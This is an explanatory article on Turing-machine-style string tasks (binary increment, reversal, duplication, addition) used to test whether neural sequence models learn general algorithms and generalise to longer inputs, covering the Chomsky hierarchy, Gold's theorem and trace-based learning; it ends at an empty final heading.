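# Turing-machine-style string tasks as tests of whether neural sequence models learn general algorithms

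## Small machines that rewrite strings, and what they are used to test

Turing-machine-style string tasks use a fixed rule to turn one row of symbols into another, such as by changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, reversing the row, copying it, or adding one to it as a binary number. A very simple machine with a short table of instructions can do each task, and the same table works for rows of any length. Machine learning researchers give these tasks to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes the instructions in, it is unclear after training whether the network has learned a general procedure or something that resembles one on the examples.

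*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a decades-long effort to make networks recover the exact rule behind their data instead of matching its surface statistics. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) describes reliable generalisation as central to safe machine learning, and lists the question of when networks achieve it among the most important unsolved problems.

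### Strings and the machines that rewrite them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, often just 0 and 1, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. String transduction turns an input string into an output string by a fixed deterministic rule, so each input has exactly one correct output. Delétang and colleagues preferred transduction to the older task of recognition, in which a model decides whether a string belongs to a given set. Recognition requires examples of both members and non-members, and in general there is no formal method for choosing a finite set of non-members that is enough to teach the boundary. Transduction avoids this problem because every example comes with its correct output.

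The simplest of these machines is the finite-state transducer, which has finitely many states and no other memory, reads the string once, and writes output as it goes. For each state and input symbol, a table gives the output to write and the state to enter next. Inverting a binary string takes one state, in which the machine writes 1 for each 0 and 0 for each 1. The output can differ in length from the input. *Reversible Pebble Transducers* (2025) gives an example that writes bb for every a and a for every b. A machine that reads once from left to right cannot reverse strings of every length. The first output symbol is the last input symbol, so the machine would have to remember everything before that symbol, which a fixed number of states cannot do when strings can be arbitrarily long.

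Alan Turing described the more powerful machine in 1936. A Turing machine also has a finite rule table, but it works on a tape, an endless row of cells that each hold one symbol or a blank. At each step the machine reads the symbol in the cell under its head, then follows the table to write a symbol in its place, move the head one cell left or right, and change state. In Jeff Erickson's University of Illinois course notes, *Turing Machines* (2016), one line of such a table is δ(q, a) = (p, b, −1), meaning that in state q, on reading a, the machine goes to state p, writes b and moves left. When the machine enters a special halting state it stops, and its output is what is on the tape, ignoring the surrounding blanks. If it runs forever on an input, it has no output for that input. The state, the tape's contents and the head's position together determine everything that happens next. A trace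 is the record of the machine's steps on one input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that tapes and heads are only an aid to intuition; formally, the machine consists of finite sets of states and symbols and a table over them.

Some definitions of a Turing machine give the tape a left end, and some let the head stay in place for a step. Erickson shows how to convert one variety into another without changing what the machines can compute. These differences matter less for what follows than the division between the controller, which holds the state and chooses the next action, and the memory it acts on. Papazov and colleagues build their whole framework on this division. Their controller is a finite-state transducer that reads the symbol in its current cell and outputs a symbol to write and a direction to move. It moves on a two-dimensional grid of cells, and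 an ordinary Turing machine is the special case that stays in one row.

### Adding one to a binary number

*Modular Descriptions of Regular Functions* (Gastin, 2019) gives a rule for incrementing a binary number that changes the last 0 to 1, changes all the 1s to its right to 0s, and leaves the rest alone. A Turing machine whose head starts on the last digit, on a tape that extends both ways, needs only one working state, "carry", and three transition rules to do this.

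| State | Reads | Writes | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | moves left, stays in carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | halts |
| carry | blank | 1 | halts |

On the input 1011, which is eleven, the run takes three steps. Bold type marks the cell under the head.

| Step | Tape before the step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101**1** | 1 becomes 0, head moves left |
| 2 | 10**1**0 | 1 becomes 0, head moves left |
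| 3 | 1**0**00 | 0 becomes 1, machine halts |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

A short proof shows that the table is right for every length. Any binary string that contains a 0 has the form w01ᵏ, where w is a possibly empty string and 1ᵏ is a run of k ones, with k possibly zero. The machine spends k steps turning the run into zeros, then changes the 0 to a 1 and halts, leaving w10ᵏ. The tail 01ᵏ is worth 2ᵏ − 1 and the tail 10ᵏ is worth 2ᵏ, so the number has increased by one. If the string consists of n ones, the machine turns them all into zeros and reaches the blank to their left, which the third line of the table changes to a 1, leaving 10ⁿ. Neither the table nor the proof depends on the string's length. Length affects only the number of steps, which is one more than the length of the final run of ones.

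The third line is easy to forget. A blog post, *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013), presents an increment machine that starts at the first digit and has a second state for moving to the right-hand end. It has no line for a blank on the left, so it works on 0111 but gets stuck on 111. Of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, it fails only on the one made entirely of 1s, so a tester who drew long strings at random would almost certainly never see the failure.

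The order of the digits also matters. Gastin notes that a one-way finite-state transducer can increment a binary number if the last digit is written first. It carries until it reaches the first 0, then copies everything after that. No deterministic one-way transducer can do this in the usual order, because the correct output for a 0 followed by a run of ones depends on whether the run reaches the end of the string. The transducer would have to hold back its output and count the ones, and the run can be longer than any fixed number of states can count.

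### The table, or something that agrees with it for a while

Suppose that a network has trained on binary strings of one to five digits and increments all of them correctly. It may have learned the three-line table in some form, but it could equally have learned to apply the increment only within the last six cells and leave everything further left unchanged. The two rules give the same answer on every string of up to five digits, because the last six cells then always include a blank and the carry ends inside them. On 0111111, the table gives 1000000 and the six-cell rule gives 0000000. The network could also have memorized the 62 training strings with their answers. Many such rules fit any finite set of examples.

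A neural network can hold the table. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that takes the description of a Turing machine and sets a network's weights, without training, so that each pass through the network carries out one step of the machine. For each pair of state and symbol, one unit computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), where x₁ is 1 if the machine is in that state and x₂ is 1 if the head is on that symbol. The unit gives 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise, so exactly one unit is active at a time, and the next layer uses it to determine what to write, where to move and which state to enter. The increment table needs three such units. The transformer version also needs circuitry to track the head's position, and the size of that circuitry depends on a maximum number of steps fixed in advance. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but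 not whether training on short examples will find them.

Length generalisation means correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. Under the strict definition of Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, a learning procedure receives every string up to some length N with its correct label, and succeeds only if the function it returns equals the true one on all strings. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) uses a slightly weaker definition, in which the error must fall below any chosen tolerance on problems of arbitrarily large size, given enough training inputs of sufficient complexity. Experiments can only test a finite range of lengths. *The Imitation Game* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and maintains its performance at 30 to 50.

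Longer strings can expose failures that new strings of a familiar length would miss. Only 2,046 binary strings have between one and ten digits, so for very short strings there may be hardly any new ones left to test. More importantly, a new string of the same length has no more positions than the training strings, its longest possible carry is no longer, and the machine needs no more steps for it than the network has already had to imitate. Every rule with a built-in limit just above the training lengths will therefore pass. On strings that exceed the limit, such a rule and the machine's table can give different results, though not necessarily on every string. The six-cell rule, for example, goes wrong only where the last six digits are all 1, which is about one random long string in 64. A longer test is therefore more discriminating mainly when it includes strings on which the likely alternative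 rules fail.

A test on new strings of familiar length is still a useful control, because a model that fails it has not learned even the short cases. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) includes such a control in a task that involves following five coloured balls through a series of swaps. Models train on examples with 2 to 10 swaps and are tested on unseen examples from the same range, then on examples with 11 to 19 swaps, and then on longer ones with up to 80.

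### The networks under test

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each position to the next. It computes the hidden state at position t from the hidden state at t − 1 and the symbol at t, using the same weights at every position, so it can run on a string of any length. The network resembles a finite-state transducer, with the hidden state corresponding to the transducer's state and the weights to its table. But the hidden state consists of continuous numbers, while the transducer's state is one of a handful of distinct labels. A slight inaccuracy at one step can therefore pass into the next, and errors can build up over a long string. In some tasks, output cannot begin until the input has ended. For these, Delétang and colleagues append one empty placeholder symbol to the input for each symbol of the answer and take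 the network's output at the placeholders.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer turns every symbol into a vector, a list of numbers, and processes all positions of the input at once through a fixed stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions. Each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between one position's query and another's key determines a weight, and the first position receives the weighted sum of the values. The formula is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. To increment a binary number this way, a position might average all the digits to its right and flip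 its own digit if the average is exactly 1. A single 0 lowers that average to two thirds when there are three digits to the right, but only to 0.997 when there are three hundred, and a network trained only to distinguish 1 from two thirds may miss the smaller difference.

Attention computes a weighted sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms, so attention alone cannot tell 1011 from 1101. Transformers therefore use a positional encoding, a signal that marks each symbol's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues add to each symbol's vector a set of sines and cosines of its position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 times that. They chose this form partly because it might let the model handle sequences longer than those in training. Length tests directly test this component, because a model trained only up to position 20 has never processed the signal for position 30. The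 fixed number of layers also matters. A recurrent network performs more sequential operations as the input grows, whereas a transformer that must answer immediately uses the same number of layers for every length, even though the increment machine may need one more step than there are digits.

A scratchpad works around a model's fixed depth by letting it write out intermediate steps, so harder inputs can get more steps. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write these steps as text before the final answer. For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with carry 1, then that 2, 5 and the carry give 8 with carry 0, and then the answer, 86. Because the carry is written down, the model can attend to it later instead of having to preserve it internally. Each step also ends in a definite symbol, so small numerical errors have less chance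 to accumulate, and a person can read where the working went wrong. Many researchers call the same thing chain of thought, though *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word scratchpad for working that later steps store and reuse. It also points out that nothing in a scratchpad checks that each written state follows correctly from the last. For a string task, the natural thing to write in a scratchpad is the machine's trace.

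### Why researchers use tasks this plain

The experimenter can compute the right answer to any input by running the machine, so grading requires no human judgment. The same program can generate any number of examples of any length, so the experimenter can test whether a model failed for lack of data by training it on more. The experimenter can make the tasks harder by lengthening the strings or by moving from tasks that a one-way transducer can do to tasks that need a tape.

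Knowledge of the world also gives little or no help, because the symbols have no meaning for the machine. *Addition on Turing Machines* notes that the plus sign in its adding machine is an arbitrary mark between two blocks of other marks. A network that starts from random weights and is trained only on these strings cannot get a right answer from other text. This is less certain for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, including worked binary sums, so an experimenter can replace 0 and 1 with two unfamiliar symbols or invent a new rule table.

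## Choosing the tasks

One task gives little information about a network, because a failure can come from too little memory, too few steps or trouble finding the right position. Researchers therefore use sets of tasks that make different demands. They often grade the tasks by the memory needed by the simplest machine that can solve each one.

### Grading by memory

Some tasks need no memory beyond the machine's state. Inverting bits takes one state. Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, takes two. The machine switches between them at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

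Reversing a string requires storing all of it, and a stack is enough. A stack is a pile of symbols in which the machine can reach only the top one. It can push a new symbol on or pop the top one off. To reverse a string, the machine pushes each symbol as it reads it, then pops them all, which returns them in the opposite order.

Duplication turns 1011 into 10111011. A stack machine can write the first copy while it reads the input, but for the second it has to start again from the first symbol, which is now at the bottom of the stack. A tape solves this because the head can move back over the symbols without erasing them. Adding two numbers written one after the other needs a tape for a similar reason. When the machine reads the lowest digit of the second number, the matching digit of the first is a whole number's length back.

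Multiplication can also be done on a tape, but it takes more steps. The schoolbook method adds up as many as n shifted copies of an n-digit number, so the number of steps grows with n². Delétang and colleagues point out that a network with a stack or tape attached performs only one step per symbol, which is too few for this method however good the network's memory is.

| Task | Example | Memory | Steps |
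|---|---|---|---|
| Bit inversion | 1011 → 0100 | one state | n |
| Parity | 1011 → odd | two states | n |
| Reversal | 1011 → 1101 | stack | 2n |
| Duplication | 1011 → 10111011 | tape | 3n |
| Addition | 011 + 001 → 0101 | tape | 3n |
| Multiplication | 011 × 001 → 00011 | tape | about n² |

Here n is the length of the string, or of each number where there are two. The numbers have their lowest digit first, so 011 is six and 001 is four. The step counts leave out a few steps at the ends and assume a machine that reads its input once and writes its output somewhere separate.

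An ordinary Turing machine has only one tape. To duplicate a string, it must carry the symbols to the copy a few at a time, because its state can hold only a fixed number of them. At one symbol per trip, duplicating 100 symbols takes about 20,000 steps, compared with 300 on a machine with more than one tape. Anyone who plans to train a model on a machine's traces should therefore decide early which kind to use.

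### The Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang and colleagues graded 15 tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. The hierarchy sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings, by the simplest type of machine that can recognise them, and each level includes all the languages in the levels below it. A machine with no memory besides its state can recognise strings that consist of some 0s followed by some 1s. Recognising palindromes requires a stack, and recognising strings that consist of the same word written twice requires a tape as long as the input.

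| Level | Memory | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | state only | parity, even pairs, cycle navigation, modular arithmetic without brackets |
| Deterministic context-free | stack | reversal, stack manipulation, modular arithmetic with brackets, solving an equation |
| Context-sensitive | tape limited by input length | duplication, missing duplicate, odds first, addition, multiplication, square root, bucket sort |

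In cycle navigation, the network receives a series of moves around a ring of five places and must give the final place. In missing duplicate, it receives a word written twice with one symbol hidden and must supply that symbol. In odds first, it must output the symbols in odd positions, then those in even positions. None of the 15 tasks belongs to the top level of the hierarchy, which is for languages that need an endless tape. Tests of language models sometimes approach this level by using tag systems, simple rewriting rules that can imitate any Turing machine.

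A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy describes the transduction, not the input or output language. In reversal, the input and output can be any binary string. The set of all binary strings is regular, since a one-state machine that accepts everything recognises it, but mapping each string to its reverse requires a stack. Inversion and duplication accept the same inputs as reversal but have quite different computational requirements.

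Each level of the Chomsky hierarchy includes tasks with different requirements. Bucket sort, which sorts a string over five symbols, counts as context-sensitive, but five counters are enough to do it. Solving an equation needs only a stack in principle, but the machine has to work through every possible value of the unknown in parallel. If multiplication takes precedence over addition, the machine must hold the running sum and the current product separately, which requires more states than working from left to right.

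Theorists also have a separate hierarchy for string functions, and it orders the tasks differently. Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Transducers*, describe four nested classes:

- Sequential functions need only a deterministic one-way transducer.
- Rational functions allow the one-way transducer to guess, provided that each input still has one output. Moving the last symbol to the front, an example in *Reversible Pebble Transducers*, is rational but not sequential.
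- Regular functions allow the machine to move back and forth over its input.
- Polyregular functions also allow it to leave markers on the input. *Polyregular Functions* (2018) notes that their output can grow as a polynomial of the input length, while the three smaller classes allow only linear growth.

Reversal and duplication are both regular functions in this scheme, so the distinction between stack tasks and tape tasks disappears once the machine can reread its input. In *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, Wang (2023) counts two scans for reversal and three for duplication. Some tasks that look easy fall outside all four classes, as Strobl and colleagues prove for copying the first half of a string.

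### How the format changes the task

A deterministic one-way transducer can increment a binary number only when the lowest digit comes first, as Gastin notes. It then needs two states.

| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | copy |
| copy | 0 or 1 | the same digit | copy |

The machine starts in the "carry" state, and if it is still in that state when the string ends, it writes one more 1. It turns 1101, which is eleven with the lowest digit first, into 0011, which is twelve. *On sets of numbers rationally represented in a rational base number system* (2012) extends the idea to adding any fixed number in number systems whose base is a fraction.

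When binary numbers are written with the highest digit first, the first output digit can depend on the last input digit. For example, adding 1 to 0111 gives 1000, while adding 1 to 0110 gives 0111.

A network that receives the whole input at once does not face this obstacle in the same form. Strobl and colleagues give a short program for a simplified transformer that flips every digit with no 0 to its right. The program ignores overflow, so 111 becomes 000 and the output is never longer than the input. This convention makes the task simpler, but the task then can't test whether a network handles overflow by producing a longer output.

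Addition is even more sensitive to format. If the two numbers are interleaved, lowest digits first, the machine only has to store the carry. It needs two states if each pair of digits is a single symbol, and a few more if the digits come one at a time. If the first number comes highest digit first and the second follows lowest digit first, a stack is enough. The machine pushes the first number, which leaves its lowest digit on top, then pops one digit for each digit of the second. The machine needs a tape only when one number follows the other in the same digit order.

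*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) splits addition into two steps: finding the digits that belong together, and adding them with the carry. It identifies the first as the main difficulty, since the second has only a handful of possible inputs. Interleaving the digits of the two numbers makes the task easier by removing the first step. A network that passes the interleaved version may therefore still be unable to match digits that are far apart.

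Reversing the digits does not solve that problem. According to a survey in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Lee and colleagues trained transformers on sums with every number reversed, such as 675 + 163 = 739 for 576 + 361 = 937, and found no length generalisation. Another group in the survey extended addition from 30 digits to 45 by using index hints, extra symbols that mark which digits belong together.

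The memory a task needs also depends on when output begins. A machine can invert bits with a single state if it writes while it reads. If it must wait for the end of the input, it has to store the whole string and return it in the original order, which takes a tape. Delétang and colleagues make their networks wait, and all four of their regular tasks have one-symbol answers, which a state can hold. They explain that a finite-state machine cannot reverse a string because there are infinitely many possible outputs. Inversion also has infinitely many possible outputs, so their explanation holds only if the machine must wait.

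Wang trained pairs of recurrent networks in which one reads the whole input before the other starts to write. Without attention, the simplest pair correctly reversed 99.6% of new strings of familiar length but correctly copied only 42.8%, although copying is the easier task for a transducer. Reversal probably gives training an easier start because the pair has to hold the last few input symbols only briefly, whereas copying requires it to hold every symbol for the full length of the string. Recurrent networks that wrote as they read, with a few hundred weights, appeared to learn copying and carried it over to strings of 10,000 symbols.

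Fixing the size of one input can remove the difficulty a task is meant to test. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that most studies of multiplication fix the number of digits in one of the two numbers. One study it lists uses binary numbers and limits the first to two digits, so that number is at most three. A transducer that reads the other number from its lowest digit then needs to remember only the multiplier and a carry of at most two. The task therefore no longer requires a tape or a quadratic number of steps.

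Because there are so many conventions, published examples need checking. Delétang and colleagues state that their numbers have the lowest digit first, but their example 10010 + 101 = 10111 is correct only with the highest digit first, as 18 + 5 = 23. Both of their square root examples are wrong in either order. The errors may be only in the description, but someone rebuilding the tasks from it would have to guess what was intended.

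### Transduction or recognition

The Chomsky hierarchy concerns recognition, and researchers disagree about whether it can support conclusions from transduction tasks. Delétang and colleagues chose transduction partly because it doesn't require examples of strings outside a language. They also considered training networks to predict the next symbol of strings in a language, but the correct probabilities can change with length. For example, if a palindrome of a's and b's starts with a, the second letter must be a if the string has two letters, but is equally likely to be a or b if it has three. A network that has learned the right probabilities for short strings can therefore be wrong on longer ones even if its method is sound.

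Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that such experiments provide evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages. Strobl and colleagues address this by changing the theory, while Butoi and colleagues change the experiments and train networks to accept or reject strings. Delétang and colleagues had defended their choice by arguing that recognizers and transducers are the same machines, except that a transducer also writes output at each step. The two do have the same kind of memory, but joining a question to its answer in one string can change how much memory the task needs. A transducer can invert bits with one state, but a recognizer needs a tape to check that the second half of a string is the inverse of the first.

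The sampling method of Butoi and colleagues requires two programs for each language, one to sample members of a chosen length and one to test membership. Half of the examples are members. To produce a non-member, the method either draws a random string or takes a member and makes one or more random insertions, deletions or replacements, usually just one. If the result is a member, the method tries again. The edited strings are important because random strings usually look nothing like members, so a network could reject them without learning the rule. The method becomes impractical when almost every string is a member. It also does not guarantee that its non-members are sufficient, so it works around Delétang and colleagues' objection without refuting it.

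They applied the method to 18 languages, including versions of most of the 15 transduction tasks. Reversal, for example, became the task of recognizing strings such as 011#110. They compared simple recurrent networks, transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a separate memory cell and gates that control what it keeps. Each network had about 64,000 weights, trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and was tested on strings of up to 500.

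The experiments used two validation sets, which are examples used to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. One set had strings of up to 40 symbols, like the training data, and tested how the networks extend a rule to longer strings without help. The other had strings of up to 80 symbols, which gave some guidance about longer strings, so it was a better test of whether a type of network could reach a solution at all. Even with this guidance and the best of 40 runs, no type of network scored perfectly on anything beyond the regular languages and majority, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s. The recurrent networks did better than the transformers on most languages.

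Several of Butoi and colleagues' results differ from those of Delétang and colleagues. On even pairs, recurrent networks excelled and transformers struggled in the earlier study. Butoi and colleagues found the opposite with the shorter validation strings: transformers averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and simple recurrent networks 60%. The ranking of the three network types also changed for reversal, odds first, sorting and all three binary arithmetic tasks, but not for stack manipulation. Transformers failed at parity in both studies.

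It is hard to say how much of this comes from recognition itself, because Butoi and colleagues also used more layers in their recurrent networks, a different activation function and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They suggest these changes may explain why their simple recurrent networks did so well. They also used a fixed training set, while Delétang and colleagues kept drawing new examples.

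The percentages are not comparable either. Recurrent networks scored perfectly on cycle navigation in the earlier study, but all three types stopped at 93% in the later one. They mostly misjudged strings with the right format but the wrong final place. By a rough calculation from the sampling rules, a network that checked only the format (a row of moves followed by one digit) would be right on more than 90% of the test. A network could therefore score 93% without being able to navigate. In the transduction version, guessing one of the five places scores 20%. The recurrent networks' 92% on binary addition has the same weakness, since they misjudged only well-formed sums with wrong answers.

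A better choice of non-members can fix this. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) uses edited strings as non-members for most of its languages, but for Boolean formulas it uses well-formed formulas that evaluate to false. The network then has to evaluate the formula, because checking its format doesn't help. The same approach would work for addition if every non-member were a properly written sum with one wrong digit. Practice still varies. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) draws random strings as non-members for some of its languages and discards those that belong to the language. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) builds its recognition tests on Delétang and colleagues' code and keeps their lengths, so the two approaches now share much of their setup.

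### What each task can reveal

In bit inversion, each output digit depends on only one input digit. If a network inverts short strings perfectly but fails on long ones, it probably has trouble matching output positions to input positions. If the network can write each digit as it reads, success shows little about its memory.

Parity depends on every symbol, so a network cannot pass by attending to only part of the string. But the answer is a single symbol, so a guess is right half the time and an error does not show where the network went wrong. Requiring the parity after each symbol locates the first mistake, but also gives the network much more guidance during training. Even pairs looks similar but is far easier. The task is to decide whether the pairs 01 and 10 together occur an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last symbols are equal, so a network can ignore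 everything in between.

Comparing a network's results on reversal and duplication can suggest how it reaches its stored symbols. A network that reverses well but cannot duplicate may have something like a stack. The comparison is imperfect because the output of duplication is twice as long. Plain copying that starts after the input has ended is a fairer comparison with reversal, because both tasks require storing and writing the same number of symbols. Success at bucket sort is poor evidence of a tape despite the task's high level, because a network can solve it by counting.

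Failure at multiplication is the hardest to interpret, because the network may lack memory, computation steps or a way to find the right digits. Addition in the same format also tests memory and finding the right digits, but takes fewer steps. Multiplication by a small fixed number, with the lowest digit first, tests little besides carrying. A network that can do both but fails at full multiplication probably has too few steps, although training may also have failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

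The memory a task requires is also only one measure of its difficulty. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on 50 regular languages, all of which a machine can recognise with no memory beyond its current state. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range on the languages that can be expressed in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, but fell soon after that range on the others.

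## What the training examples can settle

A network trains on a finite number of examples of a task, and wrong rules such as the six-cell increment rule can fit those examples too. The increment task is simple enough to show exactly when this happens, how large the wrong rule has to be, and which training data would exclude it.

### An increment machine that stops carrying

The correct increment machine has one working state, "carry". The faulty machine below has six, c0 to c5, which record how many 1s it has turned into 0s. It starts in c0 on the last digit.

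| State | Reads | Writes | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 to c4 | 1 | 0 | moves left, enters the next state |
| c5 | 1 | 1 | halts |
| any | 0 or blank | 1 | halts |

The two machines differ only when the faulty one is in c5 and reads a 1, which requires a string ending in six 1s. They therefore agree on all 62 strings of one to five digits. Of these, only 11111 brings the faulty machine to c5, and the next cell is then blank, so the machine writes a 1 and correctly leaves 100000. The two machines also agree on 63 of the 64 six-digit strings. The exception is 111111, for which the correct machine gives 1000000 (64) and the faulty one gives 100000 (32).

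On all 62 short strings, the machines also read and write the same symbols and make the same moves in the same order, differing only in their states.

For any length limit K, a machine of this design with K + 1 working states correctly increments every string of up to K digits but fails on a string of K + 1 ones. So for any finite range of training lengths, some faulty machine fits every example.

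A learner that preferred small machines would choose correctly here, because the correct machine has one working state and the other has six. Chen and colleagues prove a general result for finite automata, which are machines that accept or reject strings and have no memory besides their state. If the true automaton has c states, a learner that receives every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols and returns the smallest automaton that fits them will find the right rule. For parity, which takes two states, strings of up to two digits are enough. But ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce errors on the examples, and it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest machine.

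### Gold's theorem and its limits

The theory of inductive inference began in 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* notes that the theory makes no assumptions about how probable different examples are. The learner receives examples one at a time and names a program after each. It identifies a function in the limit if, after finitely many mistakes, it names a correct program and never changes it. It must succeed for every order of examples in which each input eventually appears, but it need not know when it has succeeded.

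Gold proved that no single algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit from input-output pairs. A function is computable here if some Turing machine computes it and halts on every input. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, describe his proof as forcing any learner to switch between hypotheses infinitely often.

The argument can use functions that output only 0 or 1. Suppose a successful learner exists and receives the strings in order of length, each with the answer 0. The function that continues with 0s forever is computable, so the learner must eventually output a program that predicts 0 for the next string. The next answer is then 1, followed by 0s until the learner again outputs a program that predicts 0 for the next string, and this cycle repeats forever. A program can carry out this procedure by simulating the learner, so the resulting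 function is computable. But the learner outputs a wrong program for it infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that the learner succeeds.

The theorem is about a single learner that must learn every computable function. Any one function is still learnable. For example, a learner that always outputs the three-line increment table has trivially learned to increment. Many large classes are learnable too. Chen and colleagues restate another of Gold's results, that a class is learnable in the limit if a Turing machine can list programs for all its members and every listed program halts. Finite automata and context-free grammars each form such a class.

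Papazov and Flammarion extend this to classes with a limit on running time. Their learner goes through Turing machines in order of number of states. It discards any machine that gives a wrong answer or runs past a time limit, and raises the limit whenever no machine survives. Only finitely many machines come before the right one, and each fails on some input, so the learner settles on the right one once all those inputs have appeared. Without a time limit, it could never tell a slow machine from one that will not halt. One of these learnable classes is the functions computable in polynomial time, which include inversion, reversal, duplication, addition and multiplication.

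Gold's theorem therefore cannot explain why a network fails at any of these tasks. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) cites the theorem as a reason to train on more than input-output pairs, but its experimental tasks are addition and multiplication. The later *Differentiable Exact Learning*, by Papazov and colleagues, notes that Gold's results do not prohibit learning a particular arithmetic algorithm.

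The number of tables to search is a more practical obstacle. With three tape symbols and three possible moves, there are 5,832 tables with one working state and a halting state, and about 2 × 10³² with six working states and a halting state. The theorem also gives no bound on how many examples the learner needs before it is right.

### Traces that hide the state

Papazov and Flammarion propose a richer kind of training example, the policy-trajectory observation. This is a trace that shows, for each step, the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the move it makes, but hides its state. They compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher at a blackboard and can follow the chalk but not the teacher's thoughts. For the increment of 1011, the observation has three entries:

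| Step | Reads | Writes | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | halt |

Their identification theorem shows that such traces are enough to identify every function a Turing machine can compute, in Gold's sense of eventually settling on a correct program. The proof turns the Turing machine into a finite-state transducer with the same table. The transducer's input is the sequence of symbols the head reads, here 1, 1, 0, and its output is the sequence of writes and moves. The learner no longer has to reconstruct the tape, because the trace supplies whatever the head finds there. It can go through all finite-state transducers in order and return the first one that agrees with every trace so far. A transducer responds to each symbol immediately, so the learner never gets stuck testing a program that doesn't halt.

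Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can also avoid the limit in Gold's theorem with much less information than a full trace. Each input-output pair only needs to come with an upper bound on the number of steps, correct up to a constant factor.

There is no known point at which a learner has seen enough of either kind of data. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no program can compute how much trace data would be enough, even from a full description of the machine that produced the traces. This holds even for machines whose running time grows only in proportion to input length.

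The proof uses two machines that can be made to behave identically on all strings up to any chosen length. Take any Turing machine T and any input w for it. Given a string x, both machines run T on w for as many steps as x has symbols. If T halts within that time, the first machine outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop after taking identical steps. Suppose that T halts on w after a million steps. The two machines then have identical traces on every string of fewer than a million symbols, so no learner can use those strings to tell them apart. If a program could compute a sufficient amount of data for each machine, one could determine whether T ever halts by comparing the two machines on all strings up to that size. Turing proved that no program can decide this for every T and w. Papazov and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no general procedure can determine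 what length to test up to.

In this example, the learner needs only one string, though it must be long. Papazov and Flammarion therefore suggest measuring a learner's efficiency by the number of examples it needs, regardless of their length. They leave open whether a fast learner could succeed with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

Ordinary finite-state transducers are much easier to learn than Turing machines. Gold showed in 1978 that a fast algorithm can learn them from a modest amount of data if any input string may appear among the examples. In a Turing machine trace, the machine's own moves determine what its head reads next, so some entries in its transition table may be used only on rare or very long inputs.

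### Faulty controllers for addition and multiplication

Papazov and colleagues built faulty controllers for binary addition and multiplication that resemble the carry-counting machine. Their correct addition controller has 11 states, including the halting state. It begins by moving right over the first number to the plus sign, staying in one state. The faulty version replaces that state with four that record whether it has passed zero, one, two or three digits. From the plus sign onwards, the two controllers are identical. But if the first number has a fourth digit, the faulty controller copies that digit and halts. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step and leaves the input unchanged, while the correct controller produces 10000.

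| Task | States in correct controller | States in faulty controller | Longest first number with identical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 14 | 3 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 38 | 5 digits |

The two addition controllers produce the same trace on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with one to three digits each. The length of the second number makes no difference. A learner with every trace in that range would still have no evidence against the faulty controller.

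These controllers are easy to detect in a test because they fail on every input whose first number is too long. The carry-counting machine is harder to detect because, like the six-cell rule, it fails only on strings that end in six 1s.

Training may not find a faulty controller even when one exists. Papazov and colleagues trained networks that were large enough to represent these faulty rules, and in five of six configurations for each task the networks still passed tests on numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training. The traces did not favour the correct rule over the faulty one, so the preference must have come from the network's design, its starting weights or the training method, but which of these produced it is still unknown.

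### What the learner reads

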